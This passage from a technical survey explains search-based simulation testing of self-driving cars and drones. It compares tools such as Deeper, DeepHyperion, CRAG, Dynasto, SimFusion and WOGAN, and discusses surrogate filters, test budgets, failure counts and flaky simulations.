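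Adding the two into one score would require a decision about how many metres of road are worth one centimetre of drift. Deeper avoids this by using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that compares tests by Pareto dominance. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Consider four roads with invented values:

| Road | Distance from lane centre | Length | Dominated by |
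|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 m | 150 m | none |
| Q | 1.2 m | 90 m | none |
| R | 1.1 m | 120 m | Q |
| S | 0.5 m | 60 m | none |

Q dominates R because it is shorter and makes the car stray further. P makes the car stray further than Q but is longer, so neither dominates the other. P, Q and S form the first front, the set of roads that no other road dominates. NSGA-II sets this front aside and finds the next one among the remaining roads, here just R, repeating until no roads are left. It then fills the next population front by front, starting with the first. If only part of a front fits, it prefers the roads whose objective values are far from those of their neighbours.

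This preference spreads the population only over the objectives. A short road and a long road can contain the same difficult bend, and NSGA-II will treat them as different. It also keeps roads like S, on which the car barely strays, because they are short. Moghadam, Borg and Mousavirad (2021) acknowledge in *Deeper at the SBST 2021 Tool Competition* that the tool had no mechanism to make its roads differ.

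Deeper keeps an archive of the failing roads that no other road dominates, so that good solutions aren't lost when the population changes. The archive doesn't exclude near-duplicates, because two nearly identical roads can both be non-dominated.

The starting population mattered a great deal. Moghadam and colleagues found that, with strict failure thresholds, a search from random roads did not reach the failures they wanted within a reasonable budget, so they gave Deeper a better set of starting roads. Even then, Deeper averaged fewer than three failures in five hours. The contest results don't show how much of this low count was due to the second objective, because Deeper and Frenetic also used different encodings and operators.

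### The best test in each cell: DeepHyperion

Illumination search looks for a varied set of tests. It divides the possible tests into cells by features that the tester chooses, such as the number of turns, and looks for the best test in each cell. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced the term and the MAP-Elites algorithm. DeepHyperion uses this algorithm to test neural networks, including Dave-2, which keeps a car in its lane.

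*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) defines the fitness of a road as the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance of the car's centre of mass from the middle of the lane. In a 4-metre lane, a car that stays exactly in the middle scores 2, and one that strays at most 1.1 metres from it scores 0.9. The score turns negative when the centre of mass crosses the edge of the lane, so the search tries to lower the score.

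DeepHyperion begins with 40 random valid roads and simulates them. From these, it chooses 24 that lie far apart on the map of cells. It starts with a random road and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen. Each chosen road goes into its cell, and if two roads share a cell, only the one with the lower score stays. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the filled cells at random and take its road.
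2. Move the road's control points slightly, repeating this until the new road is valid and differs from its parent.
3. Simulate the new road, then compute its features and its score.
4. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a road with a worse score.

Suppose a road with three turns scores 0.9. Mutation adds a fourth turn, but the car handles the new road better, which raises the score to 1.2. A plain genetic algorithm would probably drop the new road, but DeepHyperion keeps it if the cell for four turns is empty. Later mutations may then turn it into a failure that the search could not have reached directly from the three-turn road. Because the choice in the first step is random, a failing road is no more likely to become a parent than a harmless one, so it cannot take over the search.

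The drawback is that DeepHyperion uses simulations on parts of the feature map where the car drives well. It still found an average of between 140 and 213 failures in ten-hour runs, depending on the features, compared with five for an earlier tool, DeepJanus. DeepJanus is a weak baseline for the number of failures found, since it looks for pairs of similar roads on which the system behaves differently.

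Illumination does not prevent repeated failures, either. With one pair of features, DeepHyperion produced 183 failures that occupied only 53 cells, an average of more than three per cell. The final map omits these repeats because it keeps only the best road in each cell, but the tool still had to simulate them. The map can also omit distinct failures, since two roads with the same number of turns may make the car fail for different reasons and only one of them is kept. The results depend on the features, which the tester must choose in advance. The 2015 paper lists this as a drawback of MAP-Elites, which cannot add new kinds of cells during a search.

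### Covering combinations: CRAG

Testers can also plan for variety before the first simulation. Combinatorial testing gives each part of a scenario a few possible values and requires the tests to cover every combination of values for any k parts. *ComOpT* (2021) uses this approach for traffic scenarios because the number of full combinations grows too fast, reaching 2^N for N parts with only two values each.

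Take a road with four stretches, each of which can bend left (L), go straight (S) or bend right (R). There are 81 such roads. If the tests only have to cover every combination for any two stretches (k = 2), nine roads are enough:

LLLL, LSSS, LRRR, SLSR, SSRL, SRLS, RLRS, RSLR, RRSL

For any two stretches, these roads include all nine combinations of bends. Any two roads agree in only one stretch, so none are duplicates. If the car fails whenever a left bend in the second stretch leads into a right bend in the third, the road RLRS will reveal it. The set may miss a failure that needs three particular stretches in a row, because it covers only pairs.

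If one of the nine roads crosses itself or leaves the map, removing it also removes combinations that no other road covers. The generator must then find valid roads that contain them. ComOpT builds constraints into the model so that the generator never proposes impossible combinations.

CRAG, which won the 2023 road contest, applies a combinatorial model to Frenetic's curvature encoding. According to Biagiola and colleagues, the model's parameters determine the lengths and curvatures of the road's stretches. Such a model suits search because the table of combinations can supply the rough shapes and the search can adjust the exact values within each. The fitness is again how far the car leaves its lane, but the variety comes from the table rather than from what the search happens to find first. CRAG also found the most failures that year, which suggests that planning for variety need not reduce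 the number of failures found.

### Placing obstacles one at a time: TUMB and Surrealist

Drone tests suit a different kind of search because a layout consists of a few separate boxes. TUMB, an entrant in the 2024 drone contest, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The root of the tree is an empty area. Each branch from the root places a first box, and each branch on the next level adds a second, so a path through the tree is a complete layout.

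In each iteration, the search follows promising branches down from the root, adds a new branch where the explored ones end, and simulates the flight. The layout gets a higher reward the closer the drone came to an obstacle. The search then updates the average reward of every branch on the path. If a particular first box often leads to close approaches, its average rises, whatever boxes the search added later.

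The usual rule for choosing a branch adds a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried. With N visits to the parent and n to the branch, the score is

average reward + c√(ln N / n)

where c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose the search has tried ten layouts. Seven had the first box at position X, with an average reward of 0.6, and three had it at Y, with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, X scores 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and Y scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38. The search tries Y next, although X has done better so far. If Y keeps disappointing, its bonus shrinks with each visit and the search returns to X.

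The method relies on this bonus to avoid duplicates. The bonus sends the search to other branches but does not compare the resulting flights, so two quite different layouts can still push the drone along the same path. The tree must also limit the number of positions for each box, because with too many branches the search would never visit any of them twice.

Surrealist, by Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, is a simpler method that starts by recreating a recorded real flight in simulation. Like the single-road search described earlier, it then adjusts the obstacles greedily, keeping only the changes that bring the drone closer to them. When moving an obstacle no longer helps, it can change another property, such as the obstacle's size.

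A greedy search needs few simulations to make a given flight more dangerous, and the result stays close to a real drone flight. But it can get stuck on a layout that no single change improves, even if moving two boxes at once would cause a crash. Chance also affects the results, so the tester has to repeat a flight to check whether an apparent gain of 20 centimetres is real. The search tends to stay near its first failure, so the tester has to restart it from a different flight to find different failures.

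### Learning where to start: RIGAA

The poor results from random starting populations suggest that a search would benefit from a better start. RIGAA creates one with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and gradually learns which ones lead to higher rewards. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, train the agent before the search begins. Its rewards come from rules that are quick to compute and based on knowledge of the problem, so training does not need the slow simulator.

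The trained agent then produces part of the starting population, and a genetic algorithm evolves the whole population as usual. The agent's share is a setting that controls the balance between exploitation and exploration. An agent trained on one reward is likely to produce similar tests, so if it produced the whole population, the search would start with as little variety as the hand-worked example had after one generation.

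According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), RIGAA found more failures on the driving task than AmbieGen, an earlier tool from the same group, and converged faster on both driving and robot tasks. RIGAA came second to CRAG in the 2023 contest.

### Traffic that reacts: Dynasto

Unlike a road, another vehicle can respond to what the car does during a test. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) argues that ordinary search is unlikely to work efficiently when the surroundings change in this way, and combines reinforcement learning with many-objective search. In the original experiments, this combination did better than random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and Pietrantuono (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning For Online Testing Of Autonomous Driving Systems*,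 repeated the comparison under the same settings but without a confounding factor, and found that reinforcement learning did no better than random testing. Any new claim that such methods work better therefore needs a comparison with random testing under identical conditions.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, March 2026) includes that comparison. Its method has two steps. First, it trains an agent to drive a second car on a two-lane highway and cause the system under test to crash. Then a genetic algorithm searches for other starting conditions under which the agent's successful manoeuvres also cause a crash.

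The agent can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. At every step, it earns a reward if the cars are closer than a safe distance, and the reward grows as the gap shrinks. When both cars are in the same lane and can brake at 5 m/s², the safe distance in metres is

(v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2v_f + 5

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and the leading car in metres per second. The 0.2 is a reaction time in seconds and the 5 a minimum gap. At 25 m/s each, the cars need 10 metres between them. If the follower drives at 29 m/s and the leader at 20, they need 55.

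Dynasto gives the agent a bonus of 30 for a valid crash. The agent instead receives a small penalty if it cut in or braked without leaving the safe distance, or accelerated into the other car from behind. The rule is strict on the tested software because it assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, far shorter than that of the careful human driver in the earlier avoidability model.

During training, both cars always start at 25 m/s, pointing straight ahead and within a fairly narrow range of positions. This makes learning stable but leaves many situations untested. In the second step, the genetic algorithm varies the positions, speeds, lanes and headings of both cars, and chooses which recorded manoeuvres to replay. The second car repeats a fixed series of actions, while the system under test continues to respond. The fitness is the total reward from the first step.

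Dynasto filters out near-duplicates at two points. During the second step, it discards any set of starting conditions that differs from an earlier set by less than about 1.5% per parameter on average. After the search, it compares the relative positions and speeds of the cars over the last eight steps before each crash and counts close matches only once.

Humeniuk and colleagues gave every method 4,000 test runs and repeated each experiment at least ten times on two driving systems. Dynasto used 3,000 of its runs for training and 1,000 for its second step. A genetic algorithm that evolved fixed series of actions found more valid failures than either random actions or an earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewarded every crash, valid or not. An agent rewarded only for valid crashes found even more, and Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than that agent alone.

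Dynasto found 11% more failures on the first driving system, and about 78% more on the second, than a version that trained the agent and evolved the starting conditions at the same time. Doing both at once probably makes learning harder, because the situations keep changing while the agent is still learning to handle them.

Humeniuk and colleagues grouped failures by the order of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, to see whether the additional failures were new in kind. Their conclusion says that Dynasto found over 22% more failure patterns than the baselines. In the detailed results, the gain is about 20% over the version that trained and evolved together, and about 50% over the agent alone. Dynasto's roughly 200 distinct failures per system fell into about 12 patterns.

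Humeniuk and colleagues also tested how much feedback adds to simply varying the starting conditions. When they replaced the genetic algorithm in the second step with random starting conditions, Dynasto found fewer failures. The genetic algorithm's advantage was 31% on the second system, but the number of patterns did not differ significantly. Feedback helped Dynasto find more crashes, while most of the new kinds of crash seem to have come from varying the starting conditions, with or without feedback. The experiments used a simple two-dimensional simulator with only two cars, so the balance may be different in denser traffic, where random starting conditions can miss failures in many more ways.

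## Finding failures with fewer simulations

One simulated test takes 30 to 60 seconds for a car and four to five minutes for a drone, according to Humeniuk and Khomh (2025) in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*. At most 360 car tests or 45 drone tests fit into three hours. Generating a test takes almost no time by comparison, so a tool can generate thousands of candidates and simulate only those that look likely to fail.

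### What a filter saves

Shrinah and Bennett estimate that evaluating 1,000 drone tests takes about 100 hours in the full simulator, 1.5 hours in a simplified one and 65 seconds with a neural network. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 tests would fail, and that a filter selects 120 tests for full simulation, of which 50 fail. The hit rate, the share of simulated tests that fail, rises from 10% to 42%, which are roughly the rates that Shrinah and colleagues measured without and with a neural-network filter. The filter in this example misses the other 50 failures, but that number is made up for illustration.

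| Filter | Time to filter | Full simulations | Failures found | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1,000 (100 h) | 100 | 60 min |
| simplified simulator | 1.5 h | 120 (12 h) | 50 | 16 min |
| neural network | 65 s | 120 (12 h) | 50 | 14 min |

The filter discarded half of the failures, but the time per failure found fell by about three-quarters. The loss hardly matters if the discarded failures resemble the ones found, because the tool can find more like them by generating more candidates. If they are of a different kind, more candidates will not help, because the filter will keep rejecting that kind. A tester can check for this by simulating a random sample of the rejected tests.

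A neural network also needs training data. Shrinah and colleagues used 2,716 simulations, or about 272 hours at six minutes each. Their network saves 46 minutes per failure, so it takes about 360 failures to make up for that time, and they found 375 in their whole evaluation. Training such a network makes sense for a team that will reuse it on many missions, but not for a single run of 100 simulations.

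### Planned path length as a proxy

Some tools avoid training by using a proxy fitness, a quantity that is quick to compute and tends to rise with the danger. AmbieGen, an evolutionary tool in the 2024 drone contest, uses the length of the path that the planning algorithm RRT* finds around the obstacles. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues explain that a longer path to the target should be harder for the drone. RRT* grows a tree of random points from the start towards the goal and reroutes branches to shorten them.

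The proxy can rank layouts wrongly. If a thin wall 20 metres wide is centred across the middle of a 50-metre flight, the shortest way round is about 54 metres. If two boxes with a 3.5-metre gap on the flight line replace the wall, the planned path is 50 metres, the same as in an empty field, although the drone has at most 1.75 metres of clearance.

Shrinah and colleagues re-tallied the contest's records for three missions. Of 60 sampled AmbieGen tests, 21 brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with 30 of 60 for WOGAN-UAV, which learns from its own simulations. The two tools differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the proxy.

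### A simplified flight simulator

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the tool that won the 2025 drone contests. The tool draws layouts at random from a narrow family and checks each one in a low-fidelity simulator, which leaves out much of the physics. If the estimated clearance is below 1.5 metres, the tool simulates the layout in full and keeps it if the drone again comes too close. Only full simulations count against the budget.

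Every layout in the family forces the drone into an S-shaped detour around two boxes. The first box lies at an angle across the flight line, with a third of its length on one side and two-thirds on the other. The drone's planner tends to choose headings close to the direction of the goal, so the angle of the box leads the drone closely around the shorter side. The drone then turns back towards the goal and meets the second box, which is perpendicular to the first and 1.75 times as long. The second box stops the drone from swinging wide and forces it to make another turn in a confined space. If the boxes are too close together, the planner may find no way through.

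The low-fidelity simulator uses the same planning algorithm as the full one. It renders the boxes as a depth image, turns the image into the cloud of 3D points that the drone's stereo camera would supply, and passes the points to the planner. It simplifies the drone's flight. In the full simulator, the planner makes a decision every 100 milliseconds while the drone moves. The low-fidelity simulator computes each decision in about 8 milliseconds, counts this as 100 milliseconds of flight, and moves the drone in a straight line by up to 30 centimetres. It shortens this step when the drone has to turn sharply.

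Shrinah and Eder put the speed-up at one order of magnitude, far below the factor of 67 that the estimates in the table imply. If the speed-up is tenfold, filtering 1,000 layouts takes 10 hours, and the time per failure in the example rises from 16 to 26 minutes.

The rules for the drone's motion are rough estimates from a comparison with several full simulations. They leave out the flight controller and the drone's momentum, so the simulator cannot reproduce a drone that overshoots a turn. If a layout is dangerous only for that reason, the filter rejects it and the tool misses the failure.

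The tool's results also show why a tester should count confirmed failures. It kept 114 failing layouts from three missions, with a budget of 100 full simulations per mission. That is 38% of the budget, or one failure every 16 minutes at six minutes per simulation. But in the repeated flights used for scoring, only 24 of 57 layouts had an average clearance below 1.5 metres. If the same share holds for the rest, each confirmed failure took about 38 minutes to find, not counting the repeated flights.

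### One surrogate for every direction of flight

A surrogate model predicts a simulation's outcome from earlier simulations. For drones, the training data would normally depend on the mission, because the same two boxes have different coordinates when the drone flies north than when it flies east. Shrinah and colleagues avoid this by using the leg-relative coordinates mentioned earlier, which they call a canonical frame.

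Suppose one leg of a mission starts at (5, 10) and heads east, with a box centred at (17, 12). The box is 12 metres ahead of the start and 2 metres to the left. Another leg starts at (20, 0) and heads north, with a box centred at (18, 12), which is also 12 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. In the canonical frame, both boxes are at (−2, 12), so the network needs to learn the case only once. The method shifts and rotates layouts but does not reflect them, so a layout and its mirror image remain separate cases.

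For each leg of a new mission, the tool finds the largest rectangle that is symmetric about the leg and fits inside the area where obstacles are allowed. It picks the leg with the largest rectangle and maps that leg onto the reference leg. After choosing the boxes, it reverses the mapping to get their real coordinates.

The network takes five numbers for each of two boxes and predicts the minimum clearance during the flight. Each box goes through its own small subnetwork, and a third part combines the results. The tool then selects tests in two phases:

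1. **Critical tests.** For 100 rounds, it generates random layouts and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance. The list has as many places as there are simulations in the budget.
2. **Diversity.** For another 100 rounds, it generates new layouts and drops any with a predicted clearance above 1.5 metres. It tries each remaining layout in place of each test on the list, and keeps the version of the list with the highest diversity.

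Only then does the tool run the listed tests in the full simulator. The second phase measures diversity as

D = (U / Ā) × (1 + s / Ā)

where U is the ground area covered by at least one box in the whole set, Ā is the average area of a box and s is the standard deviation of the areas. Four boxes of 20 m² that do not overlap give U = 80 and s = 0, so D = 4. If two of them coincide, U falls to 60 and D to 3. If the areas are 10, 10, 30 and 30 m² and nothing overlaps, s is 11.5 and D rises to 6.3.

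The formula gives a higher score when boxes differ in position and size, but it doesn't account for which boxes appear together in a test. It can also score small boxes higher than large ones. A set of 20 tests has 40 boxes, and the placement area is 2,800 m². Forty boxes of 20 m² can all fit without overlapping, which gives a first factor of 40. With boxes of 100 m², the first factor cannot exceed 28.

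The evaluation used three contest missions, with one run of 200 simulations and one of 100 on each:

| Mission | Legs through the obstacle area | Typical prediction error (RMSE) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference, random layouts | 1 | 0.50 m | 10% |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

Overall, 375 of 900 simulations brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The share was 49% with a budget of 100 simulations and 38% with a budget of 200, probably because a longer list has to include less promising tests. The failures were fairly repeatable, as 53 of a random sample of 60 from the larger runs still failed on the average of three flights.

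The surrogate was trained only on flights with a single leg, so it cannot predict what happens when the drone passes the same boxes again on a later leg. Shrinah and colleagues attribute the larger errors on CS2 and CS5 to this. Part of the increase may also come from how the layouts are selected. A tool that picks the layouts with the lowest predicted clearance will tend to pick ones whose clearance the network has underestimated, whereas the reference error was measured on random layouts.

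Under the 2026 contest's measures, the tool had the most varied obstacles of four tools on every mission, but its flight paths were among the most alike. The average distance from one flight path to the most similar other path was between 1.4 and 2.7, compared with 14 to 40 for TLQD, a 2026 entrant. TLQD had 21 confirmed failures in its evaluated tests, against the tool's 58. Shrinah and colleagues suspect that their small box-shaped obstacles, always close to one leg, cause only slight detours. They did not test this separately, but the diversity formula's preference for small boxes may contribute.

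### When to trust the cheap simulator

The Pseudo-Random tool never checks the tests that pass in its simplified simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a low-fidelity simulator's result is reliable. It runs a set of scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator, records whether the two agree on pass or fail, and trains a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's parameters. During the search, a scenario runs in the low-fidelity simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the high-fidelity one otherwise.

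The experiments tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and respond to a car cutting in, with CARLA as the high-fidelity simulator. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway, with BeamNG.tech as the high-fidelity simulator. The low-fidelity simulators ran 1.8 to 4 times faster. They gave the software the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so they could not reproduce perception failures.

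Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with three methods that used the same genetic search. One ran only the low-fidelity simulator, one ran only the high-fidelity simulator, and one used a surrogate that predicts fitness. The surrogate method skips a simulation if the prediction's whole margin of error lies on one side of the pass/fail line. Each method had six runs per scenario, and every reported failure was checked in the high-fidelity simulator. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per run, followed by coverage and entropy. Coverage is the share of failure clusters that a method reached, and entropy measures how evenly its failures were spread over them.

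| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap simulator only | 17 (23%, 64%) | 0 (0%, 0%) | 6 (22%, 31%) |
| expensive simulator only | 76 (60%, 80%) | 129 (83%, 32%) | 16 (77%, 48%) |
| surrogate | 164 (11%, 91%) | 88 (17%, 7%) | 37 (55%, 54%) |
| SimFusion | 247 (94%, 43%) | 177 (100%, 34%) | 44 (88%, 58%) |

SimFusion found the most failures and covered the most clusters in every scenario. Its failures in the pedestrian scenario were the least evenly spread, so many of them probably repeat one another. The surrogate's failures in that scenario had an entropy of 91% but covered only 11% of the clusters, so they were less diverse than the entropy suggests. In the cut-in scenario, the surrogate found fewer failures than the compute-intensive simulator alone, so using a poor surrogate can reduce the number of failures found.

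For Autoware Mini, SimFusion took 62 seconds per confirmed failure and the surrogate method took 99 seconds, both including training. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate method took 66 seconds per failure even without training, so SimFusion is faster however training time is counted. These figures exclude the time spent checking failures afterwards in the high-fidelity simulator.

The figure of 62 seconds per failure also depends on reusing the training data. Collecting the data took 7.4 hours, and Sorokin and colleagues divided that time across six runs. If the data were used for only one three-hour run, each failure would take about 152 seconds to find, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the slower simulator alone. With two runs, it would take about 98 seconds.

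The classifier contributes less to SimFusion's gain than the paper suggests. Sorokin and colleagues also tried choosing the simulator at random for each scenario, and SimFusion's advantage over random choice was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. On the highway, this implies about 36 failures per run with random choice, compared with 16 for the more compute-intensive simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion. Most of the improvement there seems to come simply from mixing the two simulators.

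The faster simulator still misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in it on the slower simulator, and 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the highway scenario. Judging by the precision and recall the paper reports, false alarms were more common than missed failures, although the paper describes most disagreements as missed failures. False alarms also mislead the search, which then generates new scenarios from failures that do not exist.

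### Generators that learn what fails

A filter discards most of the tests a generator proposes. WOGAN, the road generator that found 3.6 times as many failures as random sampling in the experiment described earlier, instead trains the generator to propose better tests. It uses three neural networks. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers into a test. The *critic* learns to distinguish the generator's tests from a set of good examples, and the generator learns to minimize the difference between the two. The *analyzer* is a surrogate that predicts each test's fitness.

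WOGAN starts with no known high-fitness roads, so Peltomäki and colleagues had it simulate 60 random roads first. It then trains the analyzer on all the results and the generator mostly on the roads with the highest fitness. The generator proposes roads until the analyzer predicts a high enough fitness for one of them. The required fitness starts near 1 and falls by 5% with each valid proposal, to 0.60 after ten and 0.36 after twenty, which keeps the search for a candidate short. WOGAN then simulates the accepted road, adds the result to the data and trains again.

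Training examples are chosen more strictly as the run goes on. In the later version, described in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024), they come from the best half of all tests at first and from the best tenth by the end. All this learning takes little time, about 0.15 seconds per test in the road experiment.

A generator that learns from its own successes can start repeating them. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, it produces nearly the same test every time. WOGAN uses a Wasserstein network, which is less prone to this, and can also mix in random tests throughout the run. The failing roads in WOGAN's original experiment were more alike than those from random sampling, but Peltomäki and Porres later found that trained generators typically produced tests as varied as random ones across a range of systems. Their comparison used fresh tests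 from the finished generator rather than the failures found while it was still learning.

WOGAN can also get stuck if most tests have the same fitness. The best tenth is then no better than the rest, so training the generator on it doesn't help, and the analyzer has little to learn from. This could happen on an easy set of roads if the fitness stays at zero until the car crosses the line.

AmbieGenVAE trains a variational autoencoder on roads before running any simulations. In *AmbieGenVAE at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*, Humeniuk and Khomh (2024) created 10,000 valid roads for this training by running a genetic algorithm 50 times, with the sharpest bend as a proxy fitness. The network's encoder turns a road's 17 curvature values into 17 other numbers, called its latent vector, and the decoder turns the vector back into a road. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the latent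 values close to a standard normal distribution, so that nearby vectors give similar roads.

A genetic algorithm searches for failures by combining and mutating the latent vectors. The decoder turns each vector into a road, and the simulator measures how far the car leaves its lane. Even a random vector usually decodes to a road like those in the training data, so the search starts with sharp but valid bends. For drones, Humeniuk and Khomh trained the autoencoder on layouts with long planned paths. In their 2025 experiments, the method found 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the baselines on the two tasks.

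The decoder mostly produces variations on its training set, so the search starts badly if the proxy selects the wrong kind of test. This may have happened in the 2024 contest. Biagiola and Klikovits report that AmbieGenVAE averaged 49 failures in 343 tests of BeamNG.AI but only two in 232 tests of Dave-2, which drove at no more than 25 km/h. CRAG, which has no such training set, found 41 and 17. Sharp bends can throw a fast car off the road but may not confuse a slow one that relies on images. The training set is not the only possible cause, since OptAngle, which has no autoencoder, found just three failures for Dave-2.

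Humeniuk and Khomh measured only the diversity of the tests, reasoning that varied surroundings should lead to varied behaviour. But in the symmetry-aware drone tests, varied obstacles led to similar flights.

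## Counting failures when simulations vary

A failure count is the number of valid tests that the oracle records as failures in one run of a generator. A run lasts from the generator's first proposed test until its budget is used up, and may include hundreds of simulations. The count depends on how good the generator is, but also on what the budget measures, the computer used and chance. The results vary by chance because the generator makes random choices and because many simulators can give different results for the same test.

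### What the budget pays for

A tester can limit a run by wall-clock time, simulated time (the seconds that pass inside the simulated world) or the number of simulations. A wall-clock limit favours tools that choose tests quickly, but a faster computer raises every tool's failure count. A limit on simulated time is the same on every computer but favours tools with short tests. A limit on the number of simulations accounts for neither the length of the tests nor the time spent choosing them.

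The size of a tool's lead can depend on whether the budget limits time or the number of simulations. In two hours, WOGAN found 3.6 times as many failures as random sampling, but it found 4.8 times as many per simulation, so its lead would have been larger if both had run the same number of simulations.

The 2022 road contest set two budgets, one hour of real time for generating roads and two hours of simulated time for driving them. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* gives the average number of roads per run. These are four of the six tools, with BeamNG.AI driving:

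| Tool | Valid roads | Invalid roads | Share valid | Share of generation hour used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN | 1,146 | 1,454 | 44% | 3% |
| AmbieGen | 495 | 17 | 97% | 95% |
| AdaFrenetic | 126 | 584 | 18% | 100% |
| EvoMBT | 27 | 0 | 100% | 88% |

Only valid roads reached the simulator, so an invalid road used up generation time but no driving time. WOGAN lost almost no time to invalid roads, because it proposed all 2,600 of its roads in under two minutes. AdaFrenetic needed about five seconds per road and used up its hour of generation time after producing 126 valid roads. The organisers also lowered a tool's score for invalid roads, so these could hurt its ranking even when they took almost no time to generate.

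WOGAN found the most failures for BeamNG.AI, and short roads probably helped. It ran 1,146 drives in two simulated hours, so the average drive lasted at most 6.3 seconds, compared with at most 14.5 seconds for AmbieGen's 495 drives. WOGAN therefore had more than twice as many chances to find a failure.

A faster computer can propose more roads in the generation hour. The organisers ran all BeamNG.AI tests on one type of desktop PC and all Dave-2 tests on one type of cloud machine. This is fair to the tools, but it is another reason not to compare counts between the two agents.

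### Failure rates and the time to the first failure

A failure count is easier to interpret alongside the share of valid tests (valid tests divided by all generated tests), the failure rate (failures divided by simulations) and the time to the first failure. None of these can replace the count. All of EvoMBT's roads were valid, but it generated only 27, and a tool can reach a high failure rate by repeating one failure.

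The time to the first failure matters to developers who want to repair one defect before looking for the next, but it varies widely between runs of the same tool on the same software. If one random road in 39 fails, random sampling needs 39 simulations on average to find a failure. Half of the runs need 27 or fewer, and one in ten needs 90 or more. At 21 seconds per road, 27 simulations take about 9 minutes and 90 take about half an hour.

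Some runs never find a failure, and leaving them out of the average time to find one makes the tool look faster than it is. GABExplore found no failures in half of its two-hour runs in 2021. An evaluator should report the share of runs that found a failure. If that share is more than half, the median time is still usable, with each unsuccessful run counted as longer than the time budget.

A tool's speed and the number of failures it finds can also be two measures of the same advantage. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that searches around near misses. Naziri and Stocco report that Foresee found 128.7% more failures than a random approach and was 2.49 times faster. With equal time budgets, finding 128.7% more failures already means taking less than half the time per failure, so a reader should not multiply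 the two figures.

### Why the same test can pass and then fail

A test is *flaky* if it passes in some simulations and fails in others with the same scenario and software. One cause is timing. A driving simulator moves the traffic, computes the physics and renders the camera images at the same time. If these tasks can finish in a different order in each simulation, an image may reach the driving software slightly earlier or later.

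Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, also suspect that rounding errors make simulations vary. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A tiny change in another car's position can grow until that car hits the car under test in one simulation and misses it in the next. Some programs also schedule their tasks by the real clock, so a slow computer may change a test's result as well as the number of tests that fit into the time budget.

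Sensor noise can also make simulation results vary. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, noticed that both CARLA and BeamNG add noise to every camera image. The neural networks they tested always gave the same output for the same input, so the variation did not start with them. But a slightly different image can change a network's steering command, which changes the car's position and makes the next image differ even more.

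Fixing the seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, removes only some of this variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes randomness in the algorithms from variation from the infrastructure that runs them. A fixed seed makes random choices repeatable but does not control the order in which parallel tasks finish.

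### How many tests are flaky

Amini and colleagues used five setups and simulated each random test ten times. In four setups, the car drove through a small town with other vehicles and had to meet four requirements: stay in its lane, keep away from other vehicles, keep away from fixed objects and reach its destination. The fifth was the road contest's setup, which had an empty road and only the lane requirement. The ranges in the table span the results for the different requirements.

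| Simulator and driving software | Tests | Share that both passed and failed |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, contest roads | 1,000 | 1% |
| CARLA with Pylot (several networks and a classical controller) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA with its built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA with Transfuser (one network from sensors to driving) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG.AI, town with traffic | 1,000 | 23–74% |

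With the same agent in the same simulator, the share of flaky tests rose from 1% on an empty road to at least 23% in a town with traffic. Failure counts from the road contests are therefore probably much more repeatable than counts from traffic scenarios. The 1% figure may still be too low for the contests, because Amini and colleagues scored lane keeping by the car's average position over the whole drive, whereas the contest oracle uses the worst moment, which is likely to vary more. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of road tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined.

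Amini and colleagues conclude that Pylot's modular design makes it less flaky than Transfuser. Pylot's flakiness rate was lower for lane keeping (1%, compared with 40% for Transfuser) but slightly higher for the distance to other vehicles (6%, compared with 4%), so the design does not seem to help with every requirement.

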